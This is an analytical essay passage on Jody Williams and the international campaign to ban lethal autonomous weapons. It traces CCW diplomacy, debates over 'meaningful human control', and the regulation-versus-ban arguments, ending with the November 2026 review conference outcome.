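Williams accepted talks at first. On the eve of the first CCW meeting in May 2014, she called talking about the weapons "a good place to start" in a statement from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, though she wanted a ban urgently. By April 2015 she had lost patience, and she wrote in an article that month that the claim that it was "premature" to go beyond informal discussion was a "diversionary tactic". She added that she did not have to be a nuclear physicist to see why states must ban nuclear weapons.

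The following April, the American delegation was still asking for more discussion. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) looked forward to work that would help states understand "the complex issues" and identify recommendations for possible future work. Williams told Mitra that week that some governments were deliberately "aiming low and moving slow". They had met for one week a year, in informal sessions with no real status under the treaty, while research on the weapons continued.

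Some arguments for the delay may have been sincere, even though it benefited the states developing the weapons. In her comparison with nuclear weapons, she overlooks that their effects had already been seen, while those of autonomous weapons were still a forecast. In the Georgetown essay she also called it "diversionary" to argue that advances in technology would make the objections obsolete. That argument deserves an answer, because CNAS made the same one against her legal predictions. Her argument from dignity answers it, since a more accurate machine would still be deciding whom to kill.

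She treated the problem of definition as another excuse. She thought negotiators could settle the wording last and use her test of who decides to fire until then, though she admitted to Mitra that there were "complexities within that". Defining the weapon by what the human does has the advantage that the definition does not go out of date when the software changes. CNAS, which did not share her reasons for a ban, also thought states should look at the human role as well as the technology.

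This is a good reply to governments that said they could not begin negotiating, but it would not help them finish. A treaty would still have to say how specific a person's decision must be, and whether approving an area, a type of object or an individual target is enough.

Whether missile defences are covered depends on the wording. Williams had left their status open, partly because, she told Mitra, things supposedly developed for defence too often end up being used in attacks. Her allies in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) wanted to study existing systems. They asked governments to share at the next meeting their experience of weapons that already detect and engage targets, because these "challenge the notion of meaningful human control".

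Other supporters of a ban were more willing to exempt defensive weapons. Williams told Mitra that some 3,100 members of the artificial intelligence community had signed a letter calling for a ban on killer robots. According to Gizmodo Australia, the letter's proposed ban covered "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which is narrower than what she wanted. Her own moral argument could have justified an exemption, since shooting down an unmanned missile is not a decision to kill anyone. But the same system may be able to fire at a crewed aircraft, and her worry about defensive weapons being used offensively fits that case well.

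### Human control as the line for a ban

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British campaign group with the same name as the legal review. The group used the term in a 2013 memo to CCW delegates, according to Gizmodo Australia. By April 2016, more than 30 states had addressed some version of the idea, usually calling the control "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective".

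Each time Williams endorsed human control, she tied it to stopping the weapons. At the 2013 launch she called it "essential" to protect humanity from a method of warfare that should never come into existence. In her 2015 article she welcomed the fact that many states had spoken of the need for it, and said the CCW should exert "meaningful human control" over killer robots by acting to stop them. In 2016 she asked countries to embrace the principle and to begin negotiating a preemptive ban "swiftly".

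Her allies used the principle to define the ban. Human Rights Watch (2016) described the weapons to prohibit as those that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks". In a statement on humanitarian law, Human Rights Watch (2018) cited earlier treaties as precedents, arguing that states had already banned several weapons largely because nobody could control their effects. A person who lays a landmine does not control when it explodes or whom it kills, and people who release a chemical or biological agent cannot control where it spreads.

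Without a prohibition, the phrase "meaningful human control" could protect the practice that Williams opposed. Suppose an army announces that a human will always approve an attack. Its software finds forty targets and shows them to an operator, who has a few seconds to judge each one and only the software's information to go on. The operator approves them all. The army can then say that a human was in control, and if the standard is only a policy, the army also decides what "meaningful" means. Under a treaty, other governments could argue that the operator had no meaningful control and that the weapon was therefore illegal.

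Williams does not seem to have made this argument herself. Steve Goose came closest when he said that a person was unlikely to override a sentry gun. Richard Moyes of Article 36 made a related point in 2016, when he told the press that states refusing to confirm the need for meaningful control were "deliberately leaving the door open" to weapons without it. But he was criticising governments that rejected the principle, and a government that adopts it and then applies it loosely is harder to catch.

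A ban would not solve this by itself. If a treaty outlawed weapons "without meaningful human control" but did not define the phrase, the army in the example could still claim to comply. The treaty would need to specify what the operator must know, how much time they must have and whether they can realistically refuse. Such rules look much like regulation, even when their purpose is to define what is banned.

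### The declaration that Germany preferred

Germany's governing parties had promised in their coalition agreements of 2013 and 2018 to work for a ban. Yet Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that by March 2019 Germany and France were proposing a non-binding political declaration on the importance of human control. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, told a conference in Berlin that month that he wanted to codify the principle internationally and so take "a big step" towards a global ban. According to DW's *Resistance to killer robots growing* (2019), the German government defended the weaker text as a tactic to keep the United States and others talking.

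Williams came to Berlin a week later with about a hundred campaigners. At a press conference on 21 March, after a rally with a life-sized robot at the Brandenburg Gate, she told Germany, "You cannot lead from the rear." According to DW, she argued that anyone waiting for the United States to support a ban would wait forever. She was criticizing Germany's strategy; others in the campaign made the detailed case against declarations and codes of conduct.

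Sharkey said in Berlin that declarations gave "perfect cover" to countries opposed to a ban, because they could sign one and carry on. In 2016 he had warned that policies against using the weapons "may crumble as soon as opponents acquire them". This fits Williams's own view that once one army has a weapon, every other army comes to need it. Human Rights Watch (2018) had already written that codes of conduct and more openness from programmers "might sound appealing" but could not replace new law. At the end of the Geneva talks that followed the Berlin meeting, Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, listed declarations, codes of conduct and compendiums of military "best practices" among the measures that were "not the answer" (*Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*). She suspected that military powers were using the talks to placate the public.

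Williams also thought that legal force alone was not enough. In The Hague she had said that a treaty nobody implements is "fundamentally irrelevant", and that the landmine campaigners gave governments a plan for carrying out their treaty as the negotiations were ending. She did support some steps short of a treaty. Her Georgetown essay recommends moratoriums and national bans, which had built momentum for earlier treaties, and welcomes the European Parliament's decision in April 2019 to block EU defence money for killer robots. These measures would impose immediate limits, whereas a declaration would let a government keep developing the weapons while professing a commitment to human control.

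In September 2019 the foreign ministers of France, Germany and dozens of other countries endorsed a declaration at the United Nations. Wareham, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2019), called it another step towards an "inevitable" treaty and urged the ministers to open negotiations. Six years later, in September 2025, France and Germany were among 42 states that said the CCW's draft rules were fit for formal negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

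France and Germany did eventually move towards binding rules, which supporters of the German approach can cite in its defence. But the declaration was mainly meant to keep the United States engaged, and in November 2026 NPR still listed the United States among the opponents of binding rules.

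## The case for regulation, and the evidence on each dispute

Governments that oppose a general ban have stronger arguments than the requests for delay that angered Williams. The most serious is that a ban adopted because of today's faulty machines will lead to more civilian deaths if machines become able to tell civilians from soldiers more reliably than frightened soldiers can. CNAS argued this in Geneva in 2016, urging states not to "preemptively close ourselves off" to ways of reducing suffering in war.

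In September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's review conference that November, the Russian delegate said he saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions or prohibitions. This is according to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He also said autonomous weapons had big advantages in limiting harm, but cited no evidence. The Russian drone that missed its target in Zaporizhzhia two months earlier is evidence against his claim, though one failure by an experimental weapon shows little about what later models could do.

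CNAS's argument does not depend on how well the weapons perform now. It does not refute Williams's argument from dignity, but it implies that if machines became more careful than soldiers, anyone who still wanted a human to make every decision to kill would have to accept some additional civilian deaths. Williams did not say whether she would accept those deaths.

### What existing law already forbids

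American diplomats argue that the law already covers these weapons. At the September meeting, the US delegate wanted further talks to clarify how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and what states should do to comply. Combined with the humanitarian argument, this makes a strong case against new prohibitions. Using a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers is already illegal, and the laws of war give no reason to forbid one that can.

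But those laws regulate what an attack may do to people without specifying how much of the decision a person must make. Russia's delegate wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. The American delegate partly conceded the problem, listing among the unfinished questions how the rules apply and when a state must review a modified weapon again. The question of when to repeat a review is pressing for autonomous weapons because a software update can change which targets they attack.

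India worried that a treaty could stigmatise new technology and impede legitimate research. The precedents in Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) suggest that negotiators can deal with this. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits toxic chemicals only when someone intends them as weapons, and eye surgeons kept using lasers after the CCW banned blinding laser weapons. The same line is harder to draw for military software, because the program that guides a reconnaissance drone to a tank may also be able to guide a bomb.

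### What an inspector could check

An inspector can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval depends on its software, which an army could change after the inspection. A government that gave up autonomous weapons would therefore have little assurance that its rivals had done the same. Human Rights Watch argued that clear prohibitions make a treaty easier to monitor, but left the details of verification for later.

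Hardware sometimes shows whether a drone was waiting for a human order. The drone from Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for remote control, so it could not have received one. This kind of evidence usually turns up after an attack. A working radio also doesn't prove that a human was in control, because a drone that has one may still fire on its own.

The difficulty of verifying a ban is a weaker argument for regulation than it first appears, because rules are no easier to check. Suppose a treaty allowed a weapon to hunt for radars within ten kilometres of a chosen point for up to an hour. Those limits would be set in software, as autonomy is, and an inspector would have to confirm all of them. States have also adopted bans with little verification. The blinding laser protocol has no inspectors, and the landmine treaty relies mainly on its members' own reports. The difficulty of checking is a reason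 to doubt that either kind of treaty would restrain an army that thought the weapon decisive.

### The charge of "ban or bust"

A third complaint is that campaigners who insist on a treaty delay smaller limits that states could agree on now. In a 2026 opinion article, *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, criticised a "ban or bust" mentality in the UN debate, though he does not oppose a treaty. He and a colleague found that policymakers were weighing many options, which differed in how much they would restrict, what harms they would cover and whether they would be binding. Some favoured small steps, because even a non-binding text can influence behaviour and help lead to binding law. Others feared that a modest agreement would end the chance of a better one.

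The CCW's record partly supports the first group. Its members agreed on non-binding guiding principles in 2019. In September 2026, its expert group adopted a text that India's delegate described as building on those principles and making them concrete. But seven years passed between the two documents, and armies began using the weapons during that time. Blanchard also acknowledged that a more nuanced debate might reveal so many differences that agreement would become harder.

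### Two tiers, and the campaign's own treaty

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a middle course. It recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, along with those designed or used to attack people. It would permit the rest, but limit their targets, the area and duration of their use, and the situations in which a force may use them, and require that a human be able to supervise and intervene. A ship could keep an automatic defence against missiles, but an army could not send out an autonomous drone to find and attack infantry.

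Many governments now favour some form of this two-tier approach. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a binding treaty of prohibitions and restrictions by the end of 2026. Several delegates endorsed that deadline again at the meeting described in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. The two organisations renewed their call in August 2026, saying that the November conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

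Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the November conference, said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the next talks should establish which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can only regulate. A ban limited to weapons that no army could ever use lawfully would mostly repeat existing law. The ICRC's proposed ban would go further by including weapons that attack people, even if they proved accurate.

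The campaign that Williams co-founded had by then moved in the same direction. In November 2019 it published the elements of a treaty, which Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had prepared. The treaty would cover every weapon that selects and attacks targets based on sensor data. It would impose a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, by police as well as armies. It would ban weapons that by their nature operate without that control, and weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select people as targets. Other weapons covered by the treaty would remain legal, but states would have to take steps to keep them under human control.

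Human Rights Watch supplied much of the detail missing from the phrase "meaningful human control" by describing what such control could involve. An operator should understand the surroundings and what the system might identify as a target, and have time to deliberate. The machine should be predictable and allow a person to intervene. Limits on where and how long the weapon operates, and on the types of target it can attack, would keep the operator's judgement from becoming outdated while the weapon was still searching.

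Williams initially called for a ban, with no second tier of regulated weapons, and in her Georgetown essay she still asked only for a treaty prohibiting fully autonomous weapons. The 2019 proposal is compatible with her principle because it forbids machines from choosing people to kill. Under the proposal, missile defences, which she had left as an open question, could stay in service subject to rules as long as they remained under human control.

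The campaign's position is then fairly close to that of the more careful advocates of regulation. CNAS also wanted the human to have enough information about the weapon, the target and the context, enough time to decide, and the ability to call off an attack. It did not require anyone to watch the weapon in real time, and armies don't do that with many cruise missiles either. The main remaining disagreement is over weapons that identify people from sensor data. The campaign would ban them however well they worked, whereas CNAS's argument about improving technology implies they could be allowed within limits. Russia's position is much further from both, since it wanted no new restrictions.

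### A treaty without the major military powers

South Korea's delegate argued in September that the process had to include all the major states to be practical and effective. Williams's answer was the landmine treaty, which is now nearly three decades old. More than 160 states joined it and destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. Williams said in 2014 that even the holdouts largely obeyed the treaty, and she had good evidence. Open trade in the mines had nearly stopped, and the United States had laid almost none since the Gulf War of 1991. Human Rights Watch expects a ban on autonomous weapons to work the same way, by creating a stigma that influences governments and armed groups outside the treaty.

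The restraint broke down once Russia, a non-member, fought a major war. It has laid mines across Ukraine on an enormous scale since 2022. In November 2024 the United States decided to supply mines to Ukraine, which was a member of the treaty. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the text does not provide for.

Five other European members left altogether: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia and gave its military threat as their reason. The treaty allows a member to leave six months after giving notice, unless it is at war when the six months end.

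Despite these departures, the great majority of members remain, and the mines already destroyed will not injure anyone. But the departures show that a state may keep to a treaty only while it feels safe from neighbours that never joined. The problem could be worse with autonomous weapons. Finland wants mines to slow an invading army, whether or not that army has mines. If Williams was right about created necessity, states will want autonomous weapons largely because their opponents have them, so members of a treaty that Russia had not joined would have another reason to leave.

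The landmine treaty also helped in large part because its members destroyed stockpiles and cleared minefields. If only states without autonomous weapons joined a ban, they would have none to destroy. The treaty would have to affect the major powers indirectly, for example if members refused to sell them components or to join military operations that used the weapons. That could matter to the United States, which fights alongside allies, but would probably matter less to Russia.

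### What consensus produced in November 2026

Williams predicted in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs that states would "never" deal meaningfully with autonomous weapons by consensus. She wrote that they would end up negotiating the treaty "outside of the UN" unless the CCW dramatically changed course.

The CCW came closer than she expected. Its expert group spent 30 days in formal session between 2024 and 2026, working from a draft that its Dutch chair kept revising. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a set of "elements of an instrument" by consensus. They describe what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, require human judgement and control for compliance with the law, and cover accountability and risk reduction. The American delegate praised the description in particular, because the group had long failed to agree on one.

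Getting this far required weakening the text. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama's delegate regretted that the text lacked practical guidance on human control and any discussion of ethics. According to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, campaigners considered the failure to address weapons designed to strike people a major omission. These are the weapons the campaign and the ICRC most want to ban.

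The review conference opened on 16 November with Russia blocking the agenda. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a critic, gives the fullest account of how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening the proposal's main terms were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words they have not agreed on. On Friday the majority began making concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed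 to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The members agreed to do this work over the next two years and left open whether the result would be binding.

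The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament", in a statement that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, a post on his international law blog. According to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), Thöni said that diplomacy could still produce concrete results in a divided world. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "an empty agreement" in a statement that Løvold quotes. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

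The Swiss reading has some merit, because the expert group's previous mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument, and the new one is to draft the instrument itself. The change of verb may also matter less than the critics suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. The loss of the word "protocol" in Geneva was more serious, because without it Russia or the United States can spend two years arguing over whether the text should be legally binding and then veto it if it is.

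Williams was therefore right about how the veto would work, though her "never" is still unproven. The conference also counts against Blanchard's diagnosis, because the states that wanted a treaty compromised rather than holding out for a ban or nothing. They gave up the protocol, then the promise of binding force, then the mention of prohibitions, and Russia still would not agree to "negotiate".

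### The route through the General Assembly

The states most opposed to binding rules are also among the firmest supporters of discussing them in the CCW, where the United States and Russia each have a veto. The United States (2025) told a General Assembly committee in October 2025 that the CCW's expert group was the best forum, and encouraged more governments to endorse draft articles that it and its partners had put forward there. Russia's delegate said in September 2026 that discussion anywhere else would be counterproductive.

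Some supporters of a treaty also want to keep the talks where they are. In September, South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere, because separate forums could deepen the divisions between states. Far more states now want binding rules on autonomous weapons than supported a landmine ban when the Ottawa process began. However, the calls for a separate process that Reuters reported after the conference came from observers and former military officials, and no government was named as a host.

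The General Assembly offers a route to a treaty outside the CCW, and it includes every UN member and can decide by vote. It held informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, and that November its committee on disarmament adopted a resolution on them for the third year running, according to Salisbury CND's *UNGA passes resolution on use of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). The resolution warned of an arms race and of a lower threshold for conflict, both of which Williams fears. But it only encouraged "further exchanges", and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was disappointed that it neither required more consultations nor opened negotiations. The next resolution, in October 2026, had the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Some of them may be less willing to vote for a treaty, since a resolution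 of this kind commits a government to very little.

The UN General Assembly has overcome a veto before. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted the same text by a vote within a week. Four years later, states negotiated a ban on nuclear weapons under an Assembly mandate, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. If states made a treaty on autonomous weapons this way, Williams would be right about leaving the CCW but wrong about leaving the UN. The treaty would still face the same difficulty that the landmine treaty met in countries bordering Russia.
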